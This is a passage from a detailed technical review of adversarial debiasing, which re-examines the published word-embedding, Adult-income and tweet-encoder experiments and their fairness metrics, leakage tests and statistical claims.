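The rest of the list changed more. Before debiasing, only "nurse" and "dentist" were medical occupations, and afterwards eight of the nine words were. "Nurse" scored 12% higher than the second word before debiasing, but only 3% higher afterwards. The new second word, "obstetrician", might be a remnant of gender in the output, or it might just be close to "doctor". Nissim and colleagues found "gynecologist", "obstetrician" and "midwife" among the ten best answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to" in the Google News embeddings, and pointed out that such a question could be about the patients'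 sex as well as the doctor's.

Zhang and colleagues call the scores similarities, but "nurse" scores 1.0121, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. They may have added and subtracted the candidate's cosines with the three given words without rescaling the total. That would give the same ranking as the cosine but could produce values above 1. The scores also could not be compared across the two columns, because the transformation shortens the vector. The fall from 1.0121 to 0.7056 would then not show that the output had moved away from "nurse".

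Choenni, Filtenborg and colleagues later re-implemented the method in *FACT AI*, applying it to GloVe, another widely used set of word embeddings. They asked for the word that completes "he is to director as she is to". After debiasing, the best answer changed from "assistant" to "co-director", and "assistant" dropped out of the top nine. However, the list before debiasing contained three women's names (Julie, Susan and Jennifer), and the list after it still contained "chairwoman", "Debra" and "Kathryn".

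### What the published weights imply

The two numbers that Zhang and colleagues give for w are enough to calculate how much the transformation removes.

| Quantity | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| w · g (published) | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Length of w (published) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Cosine between w and g (calculated) | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Angle between w and g (calculated) | 84° | 55° |
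| Gender component kept by a vector lying along g (calculated) | 99% | 70% |
| Component along w that any vector keeps (calculated) | 33% | 8% |

Because g has length 1, the cosine is w · g divided by the length of w. For the fifth row, let the analogy vector be g itself. The output is then g − w(w · g), and its component along g is

1 − (w · g)² = 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70.

Zhang and colleagues describe the learned direction w as highly correlated with the gender direction g, and the adversary clearly moved w toward g. But a vector that consists only of gender still keeps 70% of its gender component, whereas it would keep none if w were equal to g.

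Other vectors can keep more or less than that. In general,

g · ŷ ≈ 0.70(g · v) − 0.43r,

where r is the component of v along the part of w that is perpendicular to g. Depending on r, a word can lose its whole gender component or even end up with a larger one.

The 55° angle does not prove that training went wrong, because g may not be the best direction for defeating this adversary. If the adversary minimizes squared error, the usual choice for a linear model, it learns nothing from ŷ only when zŷ averages to zero over the training questions. Let c be the average of zv. The average of zŷ is then c − w(w · c). Unless c is zero, this is zero only when w points along c and has length 1. But c can point in quite a different direction from g if words with a large gender component also have something else in common.

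Suppose every training answer has a gender component equal to its component along a second direction, representing family life, and v always matches the answer. The best w then lies halfway between the two directions. It removes everything the adversary could use on the training questions. However, a word with a gender component of 1 and no connection to family life keeps half of its gender component. Zhang and colleagues expected w to approach g, but this is right only if gender is uncorrelated with the other components of the training vectors.

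The length of w matters even more than its direction. Taking the dot product of w with both sides of the model's formula gives w · ŷ = (1 − |w|²)(w · v), and therefore

v = ŷ + w(w · ŷ)/(1 − |w|²).

Debiasing deletes information only if w has a length of exactly 1. Here the length is 0.96, so 1 − |w|² is about 0.078. Anyone who knows w can divide the component of ŷ along w by this number, enlarging it about thirteen times, and recover the original analogy vector exactly. An attacker who doesn't know w can still predict gender. Any linear function of v is also a linear function of ŷ, so the best linear predictor of gender is as accurate after debiasing as before.

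The published transformation therefore shrinks part of the gender signal without removing any information about it. This can still improve analogies, because a search for the nearest word depends on the size of each component. But because the information remains, the adversary cannot have limited what a well-trained linear attacker could learn. To undo the transformation, the adversary would have needed much larger weights along w, and it may not have reached them while the model was still changing. Zhang and colleagues do not report the adversary's final loss.

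### Gendered answers in the training set

Demographic parity conflicts with the analogy task because the correct answer to "man is to king as woman is to" is "queen", which has a large gender component. If a model always produced the correct vector, the adversary could predict z perfectly by setting w₂ = g. The adversary treats the gender components of "queen" and "nurse" the same way, since both help it predict z.

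Only 506 of the 19,544 questions (2.6%) are of this kind. Gao, Bian and Liu (2014), in *WordRep*, broke the test set down by category and found 23 man–woman pairs, such as brother–sister. Combining each pair with every other gives the 506 questions.

Even so, these questions may have a large influence on w. If v is already the correct answer and w = g, the model's squared error is (g · y)², the square of the gender component it deletes. Suppose this component is 0.5 for words like "queen" and 0.05 for other answers. Each gendered question then adds a hundred times as much error as any other, and together the gendered questions account for nearly three-quarters of the total. Removing the gender component entirely would hurt performance on the task, which could keep w away from g.

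The projection in the update rule should reduce this pressure. But the weights can stay near such a solution only if the steps shrink, and Zhang and colleagues give no schedule for shrinking them in the word experiment.

The adversary also learns mainly from the gendered questions, since z is large for those and close to zero for the rest. Any improvement on "doctor" is therefore largely a side effect of training on words like "sister" and "queen", whose meanings include gender.

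One way to avoid the conflict is to decide in advance which words should keep their gender. Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Adversarial Removal of Gender Bias in Pretrained Word Embeddings*, trained a network to split each word vector into a single number for gender and a remainder from which adversaries try to predict gender. They treat a word as gendered if a dictionary definition of it contains a term such as "man", "he" or "mother". For every other word, they set the gender number to zero before converting the two parts back into an ordinary vector. "Beard" and "pregnant" keep their gender under this rule. The method brings back the sorting of words that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid, although most of the sorting is done with a dictionary.

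### Missing measurements

Zhang and colleagues write that many biased analogies "go away" but do not count them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had crowd workers rate analogies. Similar ratings from before and after adversarial training would have shown whether the change in the "doctor" list was typical.

They also say that the debiased model still performs the analogy task well, but they don't give its accuracy with or without the adversary. Overall accuracy alone would not show what the transformation damages, because it would fall by at most 2.6 percentage points even if debiasing made the model miss every man–woman question and left its other answers unchanged. Linzen found that the standard method's accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across the 14 categories, so results for each category would be needed.

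Zhang and colleagues also did not train a new attacker to recover gender from the finished vectors. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, expected that gender would remain recoverable but did not check. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, ran such tests, but on an adapted version of the method that changes the word vectors themselves.

The abstract on Google's page for the paper describes completions free of the influence of bias, but the paper's own abstract claims only "less evidence of stereotyping", and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote there that debiasing does not necessarily remove all bias. The more cautious wording fits the published numbers better. The paper also leaves open whether the debiased embeddings are useful for anything more complex than analogies.

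## The income experiment

The Adult records allow a firmer test than the word-embedding experiment, which produced few numbers to check. Each record gives the person's sex and true income bracket, so anyone can count a model's errors separately for men and women. Three early studies trained adversaries on these records. Edwards and Storkey sought demographic parity, Zhang and colleagues sought equality of odds, and Beutel and colleagues compared several criteria.

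### A score for accuracy and parity

Edwards and Storkey used 45,222 Adult records with 102 attributes each. They trained on about 35,000, chose among models with about 5,000 and tested on the remaining 5,000 or so. Their score for a model was

accuracy − t × gap,

where the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners. At t = 0 only accuracy counts, and at t = 1 a percentage point of gap cancels a point of accuracy. They tried values of t from 0 to 3.

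The researchers trained 100 models with randomly chosen settings for their own method and for the clustering approach they compared it with. In the adversarial models, the encoder and the adversary each had one to three layers, and the predictor was a logistic regression on the representation. For each t, they picked the model with the best score on the 5,000 selection records, then scored it on the test records. They did this on five random splits of the data. The adversarial method did better at every t, and at most values of t the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Giving the adversary's loss more weight relative to the predictor's reduced the gap steadily up to a point, after which more weight had little effect.

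Edwards and Storkey published these results as graphs. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, list the original result as 82.5% accuracy with a gap of 0.1 percentage points, but say they could not replicate it. The result is at least plausible, because in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) a direct penalty on the gap, with no adversary, gave 82.4% accuracy and a gap of 1.3 points.

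A useless model can do well on this score. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has no gap, and it would be right on 76.4% of Zhang and colleagues' test records, so its score is 0.764 at every t. Their ordinary model, with 86.0% accuracy and a gap of 17.2 points, scores only 0.688 at t = 1. The figures listed for Edwards and Storkey give 0.824, so their model did better than one that predicts a low income for everyone.

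Raff and Sylvester's own adversarial model may have predicted a low income for everybody. That would explain its 75.4% accuracy, its gap of 0.0000 and its perfect score for giving similar people similar predictions. Their selection rule makes this outcome likely, because from 50 passes through the training data they kept the version with the smallest gap and used accuracy only to break ties. They also describe a gain of 5 points in accuracy over a network with no adversary, but that network, chosen by the same rule, was right only 70.2% of the time, which is worse than predicting a low income for everybody.

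### How the adversary's examples set the criterion

Beutel and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and attached the adversary to that layer. The predictor learned from the full training data, while the adversary learned from its own small sample. The researchers varied the sample's size, its mix of incomes and its mix of sexes, and averaged the results of ten training runs for each version.

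The mix of incomes selects the fairness criterion because the encoder pays a penalty only for revealing the sex of people in the adversary's sample. Suppose that they are all high earners and that even an optimal adversary does no better than chance. The representation R then has the same distribution for high-earning men and women:

P(R | Z = 0, Y = 1) = P(R | Z = 1, Y = 1).

Any prediction computed from R must select the same share of high earners in each group, which is equality of opportunity. Similarly, training the adversary only on low earners equalizes the false positive rates.

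Beutel and colleagues associate a sample containing both income brackets with demographic parity. This is right if the men and women in the sample have the same incomes as those in the population, but not if the sample contains equal numbers of high and low earners of each sex. The model in the invented example of 100 men and 100 women finds 75% of high earners and wrongly selects 10% of low earners in both groups. In an evenly mixed sample, it would predict a high income for 42.5% of each sex, so an adversary that saw only its predictions could not infer sex from them. In the population, however, it predicts a high income for 36% of men and 23% of women. Beutel and colleagues describe balancing the sexes and balancing the incomes but don't say whether they balanced the sexes within each bracket, so it is unclear which criterion their mixed samples promoted.

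Without an adversary, their model had an accuracy of 82.33% and a parity gap of 19.1 points. The share of correct predictions differed between the sexes by 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 points among high earners. Their graphs show that the adversary's effect matches the theory. Training the adversary on high earners narrowed the gap among high earners the most, and training it on low earners narrowed the gap among low earners the most. Training it on samples from both brackets improved all three fairness measures. Most of the gains in fairness came with lower accuracy.

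Madras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Adult when they changed the adversary's objective instead of its data. When they required a small gap on a given fairness criterion, the objective designed for that criterion tended to give the highest accuracy. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) measured how much the choice of criterion affects the representation. It scored attackers on Adult representations by their chance of ranking a random man above a random woman, where 0.5 is guessing. Within an income bracket, the best attacker still scored 0.85 when sex had been removed from the representation overall, but 0.56 when it had been removed within each bracket.

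### Balanced samples and small samples

About two-thirds of the people in the Adult dataset are men, as are 85% of the high earners. Beutel and colleagues found that an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women had a much stronger effect than one trained on the natural mix, and the results varied less from run to run.

An example from Madras and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose 95% of people belong to group 0 and 5% to group 1, and the representation is a single bit.

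| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Bit is 1 | 3% | 2% |

The bit is 1 for 40% of group 1 but only 3% of group 0, so a classifier that used it would treat the groups very differently. Yet most people whose bit is 1 belong to group 0. An adversary trained with the usual logarithmic loss will therefore guess group 0 for everybody, and its guesses will not differ between the groups.

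The adversary's loss is a little more sensitive, because the adversary can still assign group 1 a probability of 40% for one value of the bit and 3% for the other. Knowing the bit reduces the loss by 0.046 bits per person. In a sample with equal numbers from both groups, the same representation would reduce it by 0.17 bits, more than three times as much, which would give the encoder a stronger training signal to change. The imbalance in Adult is milder, but it also weakens this signal.

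The stronger effect came with a larger drop in accuracy. Balancing the sample may act partly like raising λ, the adversary's weight. Beutel and colleagues say that finer tuning of λ gave better compromises, so it's unclear from their graphs whether balancing offers more fairness for the same loss of accuracy.

They also found that 500 examples, about 1.5% of the training data, were enough for a strong effect. This may be their most practical result, since an organization that does not know its users' sex might be able to ask 500 of them. But training took 100,000 steps with 32 adversary examples in each, so the adversary saw each of the 500 people about 6,400 times. An adversary can memorize a sample that small, and its performance on those people is then a poor guide to its performance on anyone else. The gaps were also smaller on separate test records, however, which is evidence that the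 method still worked.

### A predictor, and an adversary that sees the true label

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler predictor, a logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w₁ · x + b).

The model multiplies each of a person's features by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the person has a high income. The features include sex. Age is divided into brackets so that each bracket can have its own weight.

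The adversary receives this probability and the true label y. It first computes

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(ŷ)),

where σ⁻¹ reverses σ and c is a number that the adversary learns. If c is 0, s is the same as ŷ. A larger c moves s toward 0 or 1. When c is 9, for example, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.02. With a very large c, s is simply the model's yes-or-no decision, which is what the error rates depend on. The adversary then estimates the person's sex from

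ẑ = w₂ · [s, sy, s(1 − y)] + b′.

The products with y and 1 − y let it interpret a high prediction differently for high and low earners.

To enforce equality of odds, the adversary must be able to use the true label y whatever the predictor outputs. But every entry in the printed formula contains s, so when s is close to 0, the adversary has to make nearly the same estimate for high and low earners.

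An adversary of this form pushes the predictor toward demographic parity rather than equality of odds. If c is large, the adversary can distinguish only three groups: everyone predicted to have a low income, high earners predicted correctly, and low earners wrongly predicted to be high earners. Its loss is greatest when women make up the same proportion of all three groups. Women are then equally common among high and low predictions, as demographic parity requires.

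That may explain a difficulty that Zhang and colleagues report. Training ran into local minima, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere, and the models were often closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results when they increased α in proportion to √t, as described earlier, and they shrank the predictor's steps to keep training from diverging. If they ran the formula as printed, adding a term for y would have been a more direct remedy.

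A rising α is not always necessary. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, let α shrink over time at ten different rates and found that accuracy and parity on Adult hardly changed. They were aiming for parity, though, and their adversary's loss included a direct penalty for differences between the groups. Their experiments do support the projection in Zhang and colleagues' update rule. Without it, training on Adult never achieved high accuracy while predicting high incomes for men and women at similar rates.

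### The published counts

Zhang and colleagues trained the model once with the adversary and once without, and tested both versions on 16,281 people.

| Group and true income | Predicted low, no adversary | Predicted high, no adversary | Predicted low, with adversary | Predicted high, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low | 4,711 | 120 | 4,518 | 313 |
| Women, high | 265 | 325 | 263 | 327 |
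| Men, low | 6,907 | 697 | 7,071 | 533 |
| Men, high | 1,194 | 2,062 | 1,416 | 1,840 |

The paper gives the error rates and overall accuracy, and the other rates below follow from the counts. Precision is the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners.

| Measure | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
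| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Predicted high | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Precision | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

As Zhang and colleagues intended, the adversary reduced the difference in false positive rates from 6.7 points to 0.5 and the difference in false negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1.

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, or 249 more errors. This is a small loss, but predicting a low income for everybody would already be 76.4% accurate, and the adversary removed about a sixth of the model's gain over that baseline. *CAFP* (2026) reports a loss of 2.8%, to an accuracy of 81.9%, when the decisions of a logistic regression on Adult were adjusted after training to satisfy equality of odds. The adversary seems to reduce accuracy less, but the two models started from different accuracies, and the adjusted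 one came closer to equal error rates.

The ordinary model's results are typical. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) trained logistic regressions on ten random splits of the Adult dataset, and on average they predicted a high income for 8.2% of women and 26.5% of men. The ordinary model predicted one for 8.2% of women and 25.4% of men.

### Who gained and who lost

The adversary made the model worse at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones. The model correctly identified 325 high-earning women without the adversary and 327 with it, while the number of low-earning women it wrongly predicted to be high earners rose from 120 to 313. So it made 195 more high-income predictions for women and gained only two correct ones. Choosing 195 women at random from those originally predicted to have low incomes would have found about ten high earners.

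Men received 386 fewer high predictions, with 222 fewer correct ones and 164 fewer wrong ones. The number of correctly identified high-earning men therefore fell from 2,062 to 1,840. All these figures are net changes, so the counts don't show how many individuals' predictions changed, and the 327 women may not include all of the original 325.

About 95% of the narrowing in the false negative gap came from worse results for men, and 5% from better results for women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without directly helping the other group, and this result comes very close to that. The false positive gap also narrowed mainly through worse results, this time for women, whose rate rose by 4.0 points while men's fell by 2.2. Women make up a third of the test records but account for 191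 of the 249 additional errors.

Whether a false positive harms the person depends on how the prediction is used. If a bank offered credit to predicted high earners, 193 more low-earning women would receive an offer, which might be welcome or might leave them with debts they could not repay. If a tax office used the same predictions to choose whom to audit, those women would be worse off.

The bank would also notice the change in precision. Without the adversary, a high prediction was about equally reliable for women and men (73% and 75%). With it, the prediction was right for only 51% of the women but 78% of the men. Most of this difference follows from equality of odds itself. With true positive rate t, false positive rate f and base rate b, precision is

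tb / (tb + f(1 − b)).

If both sexes had the debiased model's overall rates (t = 56.3% and f = 6.8%), precision would be 50% for women and 78% for men, because a smaller share of women than men are high earners.

The model does not satisfy demographic parity either. The gap in predicted high earners narrowed from 17.2 points to 10.0. By the formula given earlier, exactly equal error rates at the same overall level would still leave a gap of (0.563 − 0.068) × 19.1, or about 9.5 points. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) examines how much accuracy models lose by satisfying demographic parity.

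### Not significantly different is not the same as equal

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences could be due to chance and concluded that neither was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for the false positive rates and 0.62 for the false negative rates. A p-value of 0.62 means that a difference at least as large as the observed one would turn up 62% of the time if the true rates were equal, which doesn't establish that they are equal.

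How much a test of this kind can detect depends on the number of people, and there are only 590 high-earning women in the test records. The standard error of the difference in false negative rates is

√(0.446 × 0.554/590 + 0.435 × 0.565/3,256) ≈ 0.022.

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 1.1 ± 4.4 points. Women's false negative rate could be anywhere from 3.3 points lower than men's to 5.4 points higher. A 5.4-point gap would be about two-thirds of the original.

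If the test set had been a tenth of the size, with the same rates, the ordinary model's gap of 8.2 points would have had a p-value of about 0.2. One could then have called the gap "not significant", even though the model was trained without an adversary.

It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) recommends such a threshold for software that handles requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. If the limit were 3 points, the debiased model would meet it for false positives, where the interval runs from 1.4 points lower for women to 0.4 points higher. The data would not be enough to establish that the model met the limit for false negatives.

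### The comparison with Beutel and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues also say that they equalized the error rates better than Beutel and colleagues did. In their table, they attribute the following rates to the earlier study.

| Measure | Women, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, no adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18.8% | 3.1% | 12.0% | 17.8% |
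| False negative rate | 6.5% | 8.2% | 18.3% | 15.2% |

Beutel and colleagues do not state these rates in the text of the earlier paper, and the gaps they report differ from those the rates imply. The rates without an adversary imply a difference of 6.8 points among low earners and 11.8 among high earners, whereas the paper gives 10.8 and 5.9. Combined with the base rates in Adult, the same rates imply a parity gap of about 6 points instead of 19.1. The rates may come from a single run or from another version of the experiment. Until someone traces their source, they are not good evidence that either method equalizes error rates better.

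### Would it happen again?

The confidence intervals above account for random variation in the test set but not in training, and Zhang and colleagues published only one run with the adversary. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) cites several studies in which a new random seed or data split noticeably changed group fairness.

Adversarial training seems especially prone to variation between runs. When *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* tested adversarial debiasing on Adult, the parity gap was 16.3 ± 7.5 points, compared with 1.3 ± 1.0 for the direct penalty. Accuracy also varied more, at 81.6 ± 1.3% compared with 82.4 ± 0.4%. The large average gap is unsurprising because Zhang and colleagues did not aim for parity, but the spread suggests that one good run may not be representative.

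Training can also collapse. Celis and Keswani changed the income labels in Adult to make them depend more strongly on sex, and ran a public implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method. At the three strongest correlations they tried, the implementation predicted a low income for everybody. As recently as November 2026, *FairITR*, which uses adversarial debiasing to learn rules for assigning treatments, added a separate fairness penalty to guard against unstable training.

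The method has also worked outside the laboratory. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied it to a Google system that flags content for breaking a product's rules. To equalize false positive rates, they trained the adversary only on content that followed the rules. Over ten training runs, the average false positive rate for one group of users fell from 1.44 times that of other users to 1.04 times. But training was again unstable, so they replaced the adversary with a penalty on the correlation between the prediction and group membership. This made training more stable and gave a ratio of 1.05.

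## The case that the adversary hides information instead of removing it

In both of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the main sign of success during training is that the adversary predicts the protected attribute badly. Critics consider this weak evidence, because another classifier might still predict the attribute well. To test this, researchers freeze the finished model and train a new classifier, called an attacker, to predict the attribute from the model's representations.

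### The attacker test on tweets

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran this test on models that process tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary, here 300 numbers. A predictor and an adversary, each with one hidden layer, took the final summary as input, and gradient reversal connected the adversary to the encoder.

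The predictor had to tell whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis or, in other experiments, whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and mentions beforehand. The race labels came from a corpus whose compilers inferred them from users' locations and vocabulary, so they reflect the difference between African-American English and Standard American English more directly than race itself. The gender and age labels came from the profiles of 436 Twitter users, with age divided at 35. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time and the task labels gave no clue to the protected attribute.

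The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. In the sentiment and race setting, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes through the data was 49.0%, no better than guessing, while the attacker's was 56.0%. With about 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the gap is too large to be chance. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, an attacker reached 64.5%.

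| Main task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, with adversary | Leakage removed (calculated) | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

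The adversary was around 50% accurate in all four settings, but it removed well over half of the leakage in one and less than a sixth in another. Its accuracy therefore did not indicate how much information was left.

Elazar and Goldberg also tested the sentiment and race encoder on 166,000 tweets that they had not used in the adversarial training. The attacker did better on these tweets, at 59.7%. This figure is more relevant for anyone who plans to use an encoder on new text.

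### Why the adversary missed it

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires an adversary that is optimal and still learns nothing about the protected attribute. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary appeared to learn nothing, but an identical network trained on the same tweets did better, so the adversary was not optimal. The same condition applies even though their adversary read a hidden layer instead of the output.

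The adversary's size cannot explain the gap, because the attacker was no larger. The gap probably arises because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Each update to the encoder weakens the patterns that the adversary relies on, but the information may survive in a form that the adversary has not yet learned to detect. The attacker, in contrast, can train on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary. Edwards and Storkey had already accepted this risk when they chose to update the encoder and the adversary in turn.

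The adversary's loss is also a weak sign of remaining group information. With two equally common groups, an adversary that predicts the group correctly 56% of the time can have a loss only 1% below that of an adversary with no information about the group.

Elazar and Goldberg considered whether the encoder and adversary had overfitted, removing race from the training tweets but not from others. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Across the four settings, the attackers were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time, so the information remained even in the training data.

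They then tested which part of the encoder leaked the information. An LSTM encoder consists of a table of word embeddings and a recurrent part that combines them. They swapped these parts between an encoder that leaked a lot and one that leaked little. The attacker scored 67.8% with the leaky encoder's recurrent part and the other encoder's embeddings, and 59.3% with the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from the way the encoder combined words.

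Rare words seem to have contributed too. Ten attackers, each trained on a separately trained encoder, labelled the same tweets. For 776 tweets, at least nine of the ten were right. Those tweets tended to contain rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers were evenly split. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that training updated rare words too seldom to remove their association with one group.

### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

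Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it between 500 and 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, changed its weight λ from 1 to values between 0.5 and 5, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting points.

In the sentiment and race setting, none of the larger adversaries or other values of λ improved on the original. At λ = 5, the predictor stopped learning and its accuracy stayed at 50%. Using two adversaries left the attacker with 57.4% accuracy, higher than with one adversary, but using five reduced it to 54.8%. With ten, the predictor could not learn the task.

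The best setting differed by attribute. The attacker's accuracy on gender was lowest, 54.1%, with five adversaries. Its accuracy on age was lowest, 53.2%, with λ = 5, but accuracy on the main task fell from 74.7% to 69.0%. These attacker accuracies are somewhat too low, because each is the lowest from about a dozen settings, chosen by looking at the attacker's results. A fair estimate would require testing the chosen settings on fresh data.

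The researchers also made the sentiment data unbalanced, so that one racial group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and the other wrote 80% of the sad ones. Race then helps to predict sentiment, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about race. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, since it could otherwise have predicted race from sentiment alone. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one, 70.8% with two (again higher than with one) and 58.6% with five. Sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% without an adversary to 76.8% with one and 71.5% with five.

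Elazar and Goldberg concluded that adversarial training reduces leakage but that nobody should rely on the adversary's own score. *BLIND* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical on its tasks.

### Does the leakage carry over to new text?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, replied in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They asked whether the attackers had learned anything general about gender and age, or only patterns specific to one collection of tweets. For example, "bling" might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.

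The researchers repeated the mention experiments with no author in both the training and test data. After adversarial training, the attackers still predicted age with 53.5% accuracy and gender with 53.7%, both above chance. They then applied the same attackers to blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, and to two more sets of tweets for gender. Accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6% in every case except age on blogs, where it was 55.1%.

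Attackers did just as badly on the new text when the encoders had been trained without an adversary, at 50.3% to 51.6%, so their poor performance doesn't show that adversarial training had worked. Barrett and colleagues therefore concluded that the original experiment had not established that the encoders were biased in the first place. They added that their results do not show whether adversarial training is a good method.

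In Barrett and colleagues' test, an attacker trained on tweets may fail on hotel reviews because gender is expressed differently there, even if the representations of the reviews still contain information about gender. Checking this would require training a new attacker on labelled reviews. Barrett and colleagues also did not test race, for which the leakage was strongest and persisted on 166,000 new tweets. Their criticism therefore weakens the evidence on gender and age more than the evidence on race.

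### Better adversaries

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the method in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*. They used the same two collections of tweets but replaced the LSTM with BERT, a much larger pretrained language model. They also added a small network, the scrubber, between BERT and the adversary.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also changed the encoder's training objective. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make the adversary wrong. With two groups this can backfire, because if the adversary always names the wrong group, reversing its answers gives the right one. They saw this happen with one version of their loss. For two-group attributes, they instead trained the encoder to make the adversary uncertain, measured by the entropy of its prediction, which is highest when it gives each group a probability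 of 50%.

The table shows how many percentage points above 50% an attacker scored. The LSTM figures are from Elazar and Goldberg's runs with five adversaries.

| Attribute | LSTM, no adversary | LSTM, five adversaries | BERT, no adversary | BERT with scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 14.5 | 4.8 | 31.2 | 8.2 |
| Gender | 10.1 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 0.8 |
| Age | 9.4 | 5.7 | 10.1 | 4.7 |

For gender, the scrubber removed nearly all of the leakage, and accuracy on the mention task did not fall. This result, on Elazar and Goldberg's own data, is the best reply to them. For race, the attacker still did better than it had against the LSTM with five adversaries, although the scrubber started from a representation that leaked twice as much. Sentiment accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 72.9%.

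The gender result varied between experiments, however. In a second experiment, on tweets labelled with both gender and age, the same method with a gender adversary reduced the attacker's F1 score for gender only from 69.3 to 64.2, compared with 48.6 in the first experiment. (F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing would score 50.) Adding an age adversary lowered the score to 54.4.

The cleaning also applied mainly to the scrubber's own output. An attacker that read BERT's representation one step earlier still predicted gender with an F1 score of 62.3 and race with one of 69.7. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their training converges without leakage, but the proof assumes an optimal adversary, and Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was not optimal.

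Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, addressed the disappointing results from multiple adversaries. Adversaries that differ only in their random starting weights tend to learn the same patterns. Han and colleagues therefore added a penalty for similarity:

L_diff = λ_diff Σ ‖hᵢᵀhⱼ‖², summed over all pairs with i ≠ j,

where hᵢ holds the hidden representations that adversary i computes for a batch of tweets. The penalty is zero when the representations of different adversaries are orthogonal, so it pushes each adversary to find race in a different way.

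They used the race-labelled tweets again. In training, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced. They passed the text through DeepMoji, an emoji-prediction model they kept frozen, and then through two layers they trained. The results are averages over ten runs. The true positive gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of happy tweets the model classified correctly, and the true negative gap is the same difference for sad tweets.

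| Training | Sentiment accuracy | True positive gap | True negative gap | Race from hidden layer | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Diverse adversaries reduced the true positive gap by about three-quarters and the true negative gap by about half, while accuracy rose. Accuracy could rise because the link between race and sentiment in the training data did not hold in the balanced test data. But most of the improvement came from the first adversary. Making the adversaries diverse reduced the true positive gap by a further 3.6 points compared with the ordinary group of three, and that group's results varied by about that much from run to run.

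The hidden layer hardly changed, even though the adversaries took their input from it, and a simple linear attacker could still identify race there 84.5% of the time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tried gives meaningful privacy, and they partly blame the frozen DeepMoji model. Their experiment supports the critics on leakage, but it also supports Zhang and colleagues' view that an adversary can make a model's errors more equal.

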